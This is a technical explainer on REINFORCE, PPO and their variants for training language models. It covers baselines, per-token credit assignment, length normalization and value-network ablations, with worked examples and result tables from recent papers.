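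Two baselines can affect learning differently even when they give the same gradient variance. In the running example at the start of training, baselines of 0 and 1 give the same average gradient and the same variance. With a baseline of 0, the update only makes tokens more probable when the completion earned a reward, which reinforces what the policy has already tried, including irrelevant tokens that came with a success. With a baseline of 1, the update only makes tokens less probable when the completion failed, which pushes the policy towards alternatives.

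It is less clear whether this matters for large models. Gong and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with one completion per prompt and no baseline. Its average score on five tests outside the training domain, such as coding and instruction following, fell from 68.2% before training to 60.9%. With the batch mean as the baseline, the score rose to 71.3%. Without a baseline, the policy may have locked in its early habits, or its updates may have been very noisy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

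## How one reward is shared among the tokens

A baseline sets the level above which a reward counts as good, but one reward per completion can't distinguish the completion's good tokens from its bad ones. Suppose a policy works through a problem in twenty steps and gets the answer wrong because of a single mistake in the nineteenth. REINFORCE then lowers the probability of all twenty steps. If the policy instead reasons badly but reaches the right answer by luck, REINFORCE makes the bad reasoning more probable. Working out which actions earned the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

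### Every token gets the whole advantage

REINFORCE multiplies every token's score by the full advantage, whatever the completion's length, instead of dividing the reward among the tokens. Williams blamed this for the slow learning of his episodic algorithm, which he described as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

The update is still right on average. Let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the average reward of all completions that begin with the tokens up to and including $t$, and $V(y_{<t})$ the same average just before token $t$. These are prefix values, with the prompt left out of the notation. For a given text up to token $t$, that token's score is known and only the reward still varies, with mean $V(y_{\le t})$. The value $V(y_{<t})$ doesn't depend on token $t$, so it can serve as the baseline. Therefore

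$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t\big]$$

The difference on the right is the change in expected reward that token $t$ caused, which is the token's exact credit. Uniform credit and exact credit have the same average and differ only in noise.

Suppose that at some point in a solution the policy takes a useful step half the time. Completions with the step succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%, so the average reward is 0.4. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.6 and each failure −0.4. Out of 100 completions, the 50 with the useful step include 30 successes and 20 failures, for a total advantage of 18 − 8 = +10. The 50 without it total 6 − 16 = −10. REINFORCE penalises the useful step 20 times, but the net effect is still to make it more likely. Williams described his algorithm in these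 terms, as measuring how variations in one unit's behaviour correlate with variations in the overall reward.

Weak correlations take many samples to detect. If a step raises the chance of success only from 49% to 51%, its advantage should be 0.01, but each completion gives it about +0.5 or −0.5. The policy has to take the step 2,500 times before the standard error of the average falls to 0.01.

Sampling several completions of the same prompt provides some credit assignment with no extra mechanism. The advantages in a group sum to zero, with either the group mean or the leave-one-out baseline. If all eight completions in a group open with the same sentence, the gradient of that sentence's log-probability is the same in each, so its eight updates cancel exactly and only text that differs within the group gets a net update.

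*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains with one completion per prompt, where this cancellation isn't available and the penalty for a failed attempt falls on all its useful steps too. In failed attempts at computer-terminal tasks, 72% of the places that annotators marked as causing the failure were among the fifth of tokens at which the model was least certain, compared with 20% of randomly chosen spans. This suggests that much of the penalty on tokens the model was confident about is misplaced. Exempting the most predictable tenth of tokens in failed attempts modestly improved results.

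### The running example with exact prefix values

In the running example, where only the first token affects the reward, a baseline of 1/2 makes the estimate for the first logit exact, so all the remaining noise comes from the other $T - 1$ logits.

The noise disappears if each token has its own baseline, equal to the exact value of the prefix before it. That value is 1/2 at the start. It becomes 1 if the first token is A and 0 if it is B, and later tokens don't change it. The first token's advantage is $\pm 1/2$ as before, and every later token's advantage is $1 - 1 = 0$ or $0 - 0 = 0$. Each sample then gives 1/4 for the first logit and 0 for all the others, which is the true gradient.

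| Baseline, 200 tokens | Variance, first logit | Variance, each other logit | Standard deviation of the whole estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 1/8 | 5.0 |
| 1/2 for every token | 0 | 1/16 | 3.5 |
| Prefix values, wrong by 0.1 after the first token | 0 | 1/400 | 0.7 |
| Exact prefix values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method of assigning credit could gain more than this in this example. In practice nobody knows the prefix values, so PPO trains a value network to predict them. The third row shows the result for a network that predicts 0.9 after an A and 0.1 after a B. Using these predictions removes most of the noise, but the standard deviation is still almost three times the gradient's length of 0.25. A network with errors larger than 0.5 would do worse than the constant.

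Even exact prefix values can fail to help if they are used only as baselines. Suppose the last token decides the reward instead of the first. Every prefix before the last token then has value 1/2, so the per-token baseline is the same as the constant baseline 1/2 and removes no further noise. The fix is to replace the reward too, with $V(y_{\le t})$, so that the advantage of token $t$ is $V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t})$. Every token but the last then gets zero. Over a completion, these differences add up to $r - V(x)$, the advantage of the whole completion, so they share out the reward among the tokens.

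Replacing the reward with predicted values biases the gradient. In the original example, the imperfect network would give the first token an advantage of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ after an A, and $-0.4$ after a B. The gradient for the first logit would then be 0.2 instead of 0.25, and sampling more completions would not correct the error.

### Macro-actions, from one token to the whole completion

Chai and colleagues varied the size of the action with MA-RLHF, a method that groups consecutive tokens into macro-actions. The policy still generates one token at a time, but in training the tokens in a group share one value and one advantage. The group's value is the average of the value network's predictions for its tokens. By default, each group has a fixed number $n$ of tokens, usually 5. Other versions draw the lengths at random, follow the phrases found by a grammatical parser, or end a group where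 the text becomes less predictable. With $n = 1$ the method is ordinary PPO, and with $n = \infty$ the whole completion is one action.

The table compares macro-actions with ordinary PPO on Gemma models. Rewards come from the learned reward model on held-out prompts, and each win rate is the share of 50 comparisons in which the judge preferred the macro-action model's text.

| Task | Model size | Reward, PPO | Reward, macro-actions | Win rate, GPT-4 | Win rate, human |
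|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| Dialogue | 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
| Dialogue | 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

Training was also generally 1.7 to 2 times faster, according to Chai and colleagues. On summaries, the 2-billion-parameter model took about 1,700 updates to reach the reward that PPO reached after 3,700. On programming problems with unit tests as the reward, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 4.9% to 5.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 7.0% to 9.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On a question-answering task the reward barely changed, although GPT-4 rated the larger macro-action model's answers better 64% of the time.

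With fifty comparisons, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the summarisation result is solid but the human judgements on dialogue are weak evidence of a gain. GPT-4 and the human annotators picked the same summary only about 60% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter summarisation run with macro-actions was also unstable at a KL coefficient of 0.05, so Chai and colleagues lowered it to 0.01. A weaker KL penalty lets the reward rise higher regardless of the size of the action.

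Their ablation compared $n = 3$, 5, 10 and $\infty$, and all four earned more reward than ordinary PPO. The highest reward came from $n = \infty$ on summaries and from $n = 10$ on dialogue. But GPT-4 rated the summaries from $n = 5$ best overall on relevance, coherence and consistency. In one example, about an overweight cat, the $n = \infty$ model wrote a single run-on sentence in which the owner's second cat had the "same age and weight", although the post describes that cat as younger and of normal weight. The reward model may have overvalued summaries that cram in details.

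The $n = \infty$ arm kept PPO's value network and clipping, so its result isn't a win for REINFORCE. It also subtracted the average of the value network's predictions along the completion, so its baseline depended on the sampled text and could bias the gradient. Chai and colleagues also ran a REINFORCE method on summaries, RLOO with four completions per prompt. It reached a reward of 0.81, against 0.83 for PPO and 1.40 for macro-actions of five tokens, so treating the completion as one action can't have produced the gain.

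Chai and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter sequence of decisions, $T/n$ instead of $T$, which they say reduces the variance of the gradient. This can't be right for plain REINFORCE, because grouping tokens leaves the sum of their scores unchanged, and with the same advantage for every token the update is identical for any $n$. The benefit must come from how PPO computes advantages. In these runs, the direct weight of the final reward in a token's advantage shrank by 5% for each later action, and the value network had to supply the rest. For the first token of a typical 35-token summary, that weight is 17% with single-token actions and 74% with groups of five. Longer actions may therefore have helped mainly by making PPO rely less on its value network, which would bring it closer to REINFORCE in one respect, though this experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

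### Rewards for segments and single tokens

Macro-actions still rely on a reward that arrives at the end, but a reward model can also be trained to score parts of the completion. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, cut completions into segments of up to about twenty tokens. A new segment starts wherever the fine-tuned model is very uncertain about the next token, assuming that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. People had compared only whole completions, so the reward model learns segment scores whose average over a completion predicts the human choice. When the language model is trained, each segment's reward is spread evenly over its tokens.

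They compared segments with other units, training a matching reward model for each. Each pair in the table gives the win rates, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests against those of a reference model.

| Unit that receives a reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.9 / 25.1 | 14.9 / 14.5 | 16.3 / 10.4 |
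| Whole completion | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Rewarding each segment scored 4 to 7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than rewarding the whole completion, and 3 to 12 points higher on Arena-Hard. Rewarding each token helped two of the models and gave mixed results for Phi-3-mini, which had already gone through preference tuning. Yin and colleagues think tokens are too small to judge, since many are word fragments whose contribution depends on what follows.

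In a further run with Phi-3-mini, the segment reward model gave only one reward, at the end, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell back to 27.2%. The gain therefore came from the placement of the rewards, not from better scoring of the whole completion. In another run, the ordinary whole-completion reward model scored each segment, and the win rate was 14.4%, lower than before training. A reward model trained on finished answers apparently scores unfinished ones inaccurately.

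The method was also sensitive to how rewards were scaled. PPO implementations usually rescale rewards by their mean and standard deviation, and Yin and colleagues had to make both depend on the position in the text. Without any rescaling, segment rewards achieved only 19.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.1% for one reward per completion, so poor scaling can outweigh the benefit of finer credit.

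Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, assign rewards to individual tokens. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a separate policy with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. Each token's reward is then proportional to $\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}} / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable DPO has made the token. RTO also gives an ordinary reward for the whole completion at the end. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, Zhong and colleagues varied where these rewards were placed while keeping PPO as the algorithm. The last row is standard PPO without the DPO rewards.

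| Placement of the rewards | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| At each token (RTO) | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| All at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| At each token, then subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary reward only (PPO) | 19.5 | 16.2 |

The most informative row is the fourth, where the sum of all the DPO rewards is subtracted from the last token's reward, so each completion's total is the ordinary reward. The result is nearly the same as for RTO, which means the DPO rewards helped by coming earlier in the completion, not by changing what the policy was trained to maximize.

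A short calculation shows why. Let $g_t$ be the DPO reward at token $t$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards still to come from token $t$ onwards add up to

$$r - \sum_{s<t} g_s$$

The sum depends only on tokens before $t$, so it is a baseline that varies with the prefix. If DPO has learned which tokens lead to good answers, the running total of its rewards roughly tracks the prefix value, and subtracting it removes noise. Plain whole-completion REINFORCE would not benefit from this arrangement, because it multiplies every token's score by the total reward, which is unchanged.

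Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for token rewards. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and completions of length $H$, finding the best completion from whole-completion rewards alone can take $A^H$ trials. With token rewards, a learner can rule out every completion that shares a bad prefix, so it needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ trials, where $\xi$ is small if the best completion is fairly probable under an ideal policy. With two tokens, length 3 and $\xi = 1$, this is 4 trials instead of 8. But the proof assumes that the token rewards are the ideal policy's own log-probabilities, which already contain the answer. The experiment, in which RTO matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data, is better evidence.

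These two studies used PPO with a value network in all their whole-completion arms. They show that PPO does better when the reward arrives in pieces, but not that REINFORCE does worse with a single reward. A method that relies on a value network to carry credit backwards has more to gain from early rewards than one that gives every token the final reward directly.

### Prefix values from fresh samples

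A language model can restart from any prefix, so one can measure a prefix's value instead of predicting it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) splits each solution to a mathematics problem into reasoning steps, samples several new continuations from the end of each step, and takes their average reward as the value of that prefix. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. This method removes PPO's value network and keeps the rest of the algorithm.

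The estimates are unbiased, but if a prefix leads to success half the time, the average of nine continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17. That is small enough to detect a step that ruins a solution, but too large to detect one that changes the chance of success by 2%. In the running example, a single continuation from any prefix after the first token gives the exact value, because the first token determines the reward.

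VinePPO outperformed PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, with models of about 1 and 7 billion parameters. It reached PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and in up to three times less time, even though each update took longer. The value networks in the PPO runs were poor at identifying the best of several possible next steps, often not much better than chance. Mathematics is the clearest case for finer credit because the outcome often depends on a single step, and a program can check any number of continuations with little compute. For a ten-step solution with nine continuations per step, though, the method generates 90 extra continuations that the policy doesn't train on. The same compute could generate many more ordinary completions, each of which would contribute to the gradient.

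### Hindsight credit for agents

For agents that act over many turns, restarting from the middle is harder, because the search engine or game has to return to the same state too. Jiang and colleagues instead use hindsight, which means asking which actions turn up unusually often in attempts that succeeded. With rewards of 0 and 1, Bayes' rule makes this equivalent to asking how much an action helps:

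$$\frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{action})} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{success})}$$

Both sides of the equation are conditional on a given situation. In the earlier example with the useful step, 75% of successful completions contain the step, compared with 50% of all completions. The ratio is 1.5, the same as 0.6 divided by 0.4.

Counting doesn't work for free text, since an agent rarely writes the same search query twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore convert each turn and its context into a vector with a small language model, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. They then compute the least total movement needed to shift the points for all turns onto the points for turns from successful attempts (the Wasserstein distance). The calculation also gives each turn a score, which is higher for turns that resemble those from successful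 attempts. Their Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO) mixes this score with GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks with a search engine, and the success rate in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. The online version takes its successful attempts from the current policy, and the offline version takes them from a fixed set collected before training.

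| Method | Search, 3B | Search, 7B | TextCraft, 3B | TextCraft, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76 | 89 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81 | 87 |
| HPO, online | 37.5 | 44.1 | 84 | 93 |
| HPO, offline | 39.2 | 43.9 | 86 | 93 |

The gain over the better of the two older methods is 3 to 5 points on both search and the game, with less than 1% more computing time. For the smaller model, the offline version gained about as much over GRPO on questions that need several searches (4.5 percentage points) as on single-step ones (4.6). Jiang and colleagues say the gain is especially pronounced on the multi-step questions, where good credit assignment should matter most, but it is larger only relative to the lower starting accuracy on those questions.

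The score rewards resemblance to past successes, so it can also favour habits that merely accompanied them. Jiang and colleagues accept some bias in return for less noise. In one run they removed the final-outcome reward from the advantage and trained on the scores alone. The policy still improved steadily and ended only slightly worse, so the scores must carry information about which turns help. The offline version also provides a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, where GRPO provides none.

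### Long and short completions

So far each token's credit has been a question of the advantage. The loss function also sets how much each token counts, through the way it averages. The derivation of REINFORCE gives a sum over the tokens of each completion and an average over the $B$ completions in the batch. Many programs divide by the number of tokens, in one of two ways. With $A_i$ for the advantage of completion $i$, $T_i$ for its length and $S_i$ for its score, the updates are

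$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_i A_i\, S_i}_{\text{as derived}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i A_i\, S_i}_{\text{average over all tokens}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{A_i}{T_i}\, S_i}_{\text{average within each completion}}$$

Averaging over all tokens in the batch divides every completion's contribution by the same number. This changes the size of the step but not its direction, and a completion with three times as many tokens still has three times the total weight, as in the derivation. Averaging within each completion gives all completions equal total weight, so a token in a long completion has less weight than a token in a short one.

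The second choice changes the objective. By the log-derivative trick, averaging within completions follows the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x, y) - b}{T}\right]$$

with $b$ held constant. A correct answer with a positive advantage is worth more if it is short. A wrong answer with a negative advantage costs less if it is long. Suppose the advantage is −0.5 for a wrong answer. Each of its tokens then has a weight of −0.005 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.0005 if it has 1,000.

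Zichen Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO. Reasoning models trained with GRPO tend to write increasingly long answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu's group argued that dividing by length caused part of this growth, especially in wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, and it made wrong answers shorter while maintaining accuracy.

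The baseline normally drops out of the average gradient, but averaging within completions also makes it contribute $-b\, \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[1/T]$, which pushes towards longer completions when $b$ is positive. For example, if the policy always gets a problem wrong, all its completions for that problem have the same reward, so the true gradient is zero. But if the baseline is a batch average reward of 0.5, averaging within completions still shifts the policy towards longer wrong completions. A group mean avoids this case, because all the advantages for that problem would be zero.

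Hu and colleagues nevertheless recommend averaging within each completion when the baseline is a batch mean. Their reason is a different imbalance. The advantages in the batch sum to zero, so with this average the positive and negative weights balance. With the average over all tokens, each token of completion $i$ has weight $A_i / \sum_j T_j$, and the weights add up to

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i\, T_i}{\sum_j T_j} = \frac{\frac{1}{B}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(T_i - \bar T)}{\bar T} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, T)}{\bar T}$$

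where $\bar r$ and $\bar T$ are the batch averages. The first step uses $\sum_i A_i = 0$ to subtract $\bar T$ from each length. Suppose half the answers are correct with 100 tokens and half are wrong with 300. The covariance is −50 and the mean length 200, so the weights add up to −0.25. Correct answers contribute +0.125 and wrong ones −0.375. With a group mean, only the covariance among answers to the same prompt remains, which is small if those answers have similar lengths.

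Hu and colleagues blame this surplus of negative weight for a tool-use run in which answers grew until 45% of them hit the length limit. The covariance alone doesn't explain the growth. Scores average to zero over samples from the current policy, so for those samples the surplus adds noise but no bias. The true gradient also penalises long failures in full, which should if anything make them rarer. However, the run used completions from slightly older policies, and persistently lowering the probability of whatever the policy had just written may have had effects that the average gradient doesn't capture.

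Balancing the weights this way also keeps the updates to shared text from cancelling. If a correct answer of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 300 open with the same sentence, their advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel on that sentence under the average over all tokens. Dividing by length changes them to +0.005 and −0.0017, so the sentence becomes more probable even though it made no difference to the outcome.

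OPO's length-weighted baseline makes $\sum_i (r_i - b)\, T_i$ exactly zero, so the positive and negative weights balance without dividing by each completion's length. In the example, $b$ is 0.25, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 on each of their 100 tokens, and wrong ones have −0.25 on each of their 300. Long failures keep their full weight relative to short ones. The advantages no longer sum to zero, so the shared opening sentence again gets a small net push. That push is noise and averages out over many batches, unlike the bias from dividing by length.

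## What PPO adds, and what happens when each part is removed

John Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017 for games and simulated robots. Its parts address three weaknesses of REINFORCE: noisy gradients, credit spread evenly over all tokens, and completions that can be used for only one update. Each part has a setting that switches it off. With every part off, PPO is REINFORCE, so researchers can test which parts a language model needs.

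### The parts and their formulas

PPO uses the token-level form, with the reward model's output on the last token and the KL penalty split among the tokens. With $\ell_t$ again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model at token $t$, the rewards are

$$R_t = -\beta\,\ell_t \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad R_T = r(x, y) - \beta\,\ell_T$$

The value network $V_\phi$ predicts the reward still to come from a prefix. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error between its predictions and a target computed from the rewards. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then turns the predictions into an advantage for each token. It starts from the change in predicted reward at that token,

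$$\delta_t = R_t + V_\phi(y_{\le t}) - V_\phi(y_{<t})$$

where the value after the last token is zero, and adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

(The general formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here.) Without the KL terms, the same sum can be written as

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V_\phi(y_{<t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}\, r(x, y) \;-\; V_\phi(y_{<t})$$

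The first two terms are a weighted average of the network's later predictions and the actual reward. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the actual reward gets only 0.6% of the weight for a token 100 positions before the end.

The running example shows the tradeoff that $\lambda$ controls. The completion has 200 tokens, and the value network from the previous section makes predictions that are wrong by 0.1 after the first token. The true gradient for the first logit is 0.25.

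| $\lambda$ | Average gradient, first logit | Standard deviation of the whole estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.207 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

A smaller $\lambda$ reduces noise but biases the gradient with the value network's error. Larger batches average out the noise but not the bias, so the best $\lambda$ depends on the batch size. In this example, $\lambda = 0.95$ has a smaller mean squared error than $\lambda = 1$ up to about 190 completions, and a larger one beyond that. The bias here only shortens the gradient, but a real network's errors vary from prefix to prefix and can also change the gradient's direction.

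The remaining parts exist because generation is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of completions. An importance ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the policy's changes since the first step, and clipping limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

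Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the batch's first update, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.50 and has a positive advantage. Once its probability reaches 0.60, the objective stops rising and the token's gradient vanishes. If updates for other tokens have lowered its probability to 0.30, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises it. For a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes below 0.40. Probabilities can still move past these boundaries, because tokens share parameters and an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

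| Part | Problem it addresses | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for each prefix | Noise from a single baseline per completion | Use one baseline per prompt |
| $\lambda$ below 1 | Noise from everything that happens after a token | Set $\lambda = 1$ |
| Several updates per batch | Slow generation | Take one update |
| Clipped ratio | Large, damaging updates on reused completions | Inactive with one update |

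### From PPO back to REINFORCE

Start with $\lambda = 1$. In the sum of the $\delta$ terms, every prediction after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \delta_s = \sum_{s=t}^{T} R_s - V_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The advantage is now the actual reward from token $t$ onwards, minus a learned baseline for the prefix. With a single reward at the end and no KL penalty, it is $r(x, y) - V_\phi(y_{<t})$, which is how *EVPO* (2026) writes PPO's advantage for tasks with checkable answers. Errors in the value network can no longer bias the gradient, because the network is only a baseline.

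Next, take one update per batch. The current policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are then identical, every ratio is 1, and clipping has nothing to act on. The ratio's gradient is still there:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho_t = \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t = \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

What remains of PPO is token-level REINFORCE with a learned baseline, the method that Ahmadian and colleagues call Vanilla Policy Gradient:

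$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T} R_s - V_\phi(y_{<t})\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

The last change replaces $V_\phi(y_{<t})$ with one number $b$ for the prompt. Without the KL terms, the advantage is the same for every token, so it factors out of the sum and leaves $(r(x, y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the whole-completion form. With the KL terms, the whole-completion form also includes the log-ratios of earlier tokens in each token's advantage, which adds noise but no bias.

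### Ablations on short answers

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the first of these steps on Llama-7B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue dataset. They ran PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Training reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They use this result to argue that reducing noise isn't worth biasing the gradient.

Switching off clipping for both the policy and the value network did not hurt the reward, and may have helped slightly. Removing the ratio as well did not hurt it either. Across all the models and datasets tested, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. That figure is low partly because training took only two gradient steps per batch, and all the ratios equal 1 on the first step, so only the second could clip anything.

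These are early results, from models of about 7 billion parameters that wrote answers of a few dozen tokens. A poorly trained value network may also have hurt PPO in these runs. With Llama, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39 for Vanilla Policy Gradient. Later work on long reasoning traced a similar shortening to a badly initialised value network, though nobody has shown that this was the cause here.

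Clipping has a larger effect when each set of samples is used for more updates. *VAPO* (2025), a PPO variant for mathematical reasoning from ByteDance, samples 8,192 completions at a time and splits them into batches of 512, which gives 16 updates per pass. It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. Without this change, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 60% to 46%, so the gain came from loosening the clipping.

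### Repairing the value network for long reasoning

Defenders of value networks accept that standard PPO does badly on long completions, but they blame how it trains the value network. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) identified two faults in that training in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

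One fault is that programs often initialise the value network from the reward model, which is trained to score text only at its last token and tends to give unfinished answers low rewards. The value predictions therefore drift upwards as a completion grows, making nearly every $\delta_t$ too high. If they rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, a token far from the end gets an undeserved advantage of about $0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2$, while a token near the end gets less. In the experiments, this bias favoured early tokens, the answers became much shorter, and accuracy fell too.

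The other fault is in the value network's training targets. PPO commonly computes them with the same $\lambda$, so the final reward has little effect on the targets for early prefixes, and the network learns mostly from its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the first fault by training the value network on completions from the frozen starting policy before any reinforcement learning. To fix the second, they set $\lambda = 1$ for the value network's targets and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. They call the result VC-PPO. The table gives AIME accuracy with the context limited to about 8,000 tokens.

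| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ settings | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With twice the context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Outside competition mathematics, on graduate-level science questions and Codeforces programming problems, the methods scored within a point of each other. Accuracy also varied with the amount of value pretraining. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

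The two repairs change the verdict on $\lambda$. With the value network's own setting fixed at 1, Yuan and colleagues varied the policy's.

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The unbiased setting is the worst here, whereas it was the best for Ahmadian and colleagues. The two results are compatible if relying on the value network's predictions helps only once they are accurate. Long completions also have more noise for the predictions to remove. Even at 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.004% for a token 1,000 positions before the end, so the policy was learning almost entirely from the predictions.

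When $\lambda < 1$ in this formula, errors in the value function's predictions bias the gradient, as in the 200-token example. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used here without adding bias, but that is true only at $\lambda = 1$.

VAPO builds on this work. It keeps the value pretraining and the separate settings, and lets the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the completion's length $T$:

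$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, T}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. On the same base model, *VAPO* reports 60.4% on AIME 2024, against 50% for DAPO, a strong GRPO variant without a value network, and 5% for standard PPO. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60% or 61%. Removing one component at a time gave these results:

| Component removed | AIME 2024 |
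|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11% |
| Separate $\lambda$ settings | 33% |
| Length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Average over all tokens in the loss | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54% |
| Several completions per prompt | 55% |

The first three rows show how much a value network depends on its training. They don't show that the value network alone accounts for VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trains on its own correct answers with an extra supervised loss. Without that loss, the lead is about four points.

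*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind FlashREINFORCE) used the simpler setting $\lambda = 1$, with one policy update per batch and no KL penalty. The value network took 12 smaller steps on each batch, since older data harms its training less than the policy's. By the reduction above, the paper's "vanilla PPO" is REINFORCE with a learned prefix baseline.

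Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's model from the same base, trained with GRPO, had scored 47.0% after about ten times as many steps. The training data differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. In the paper's own experiments, reward rose faster and more steadily with $\lambda = 1$ than with 0.95, and a single policy update per batch did better than several.

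This contradicts the VC-PPO sweep, where $\lambda = 1$ came last. Batch size may partly explain the difference. Each policy update in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* averaged over 8,192 completions (64 for each of 128 prompts), and averaging over that many makes a noisy but unbiased estimate more useful. The value network also started from the base model with a random output layer, which avoids the upward drift inherited from a reward model.

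### When the policy gets one attempt per prompt

A learned baseline has a clearer purpose when a completion has no others from the same prompt to compare with. This mainly applies to training agents, because their attempts vary widely in length and a group has to wait for its slowest attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples one completion per prompt and trains a value network. Its method, SAO, was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

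SAO also had to change how the value network is trained. It pretrains the network on a large amount of data, then updates it twice for every policy update, keeping its attention layers frozen. The advantage calculation skips tool outputs because the policy didn't write them. SAO uses the same length-dependent $\lambda$ as VAPO, but with $\alpha = 1.5$ instead of 0.05. For the first token of a long completion, this gives the actual reward a weight of about 51%, compared with almost none under VAPO's setting.

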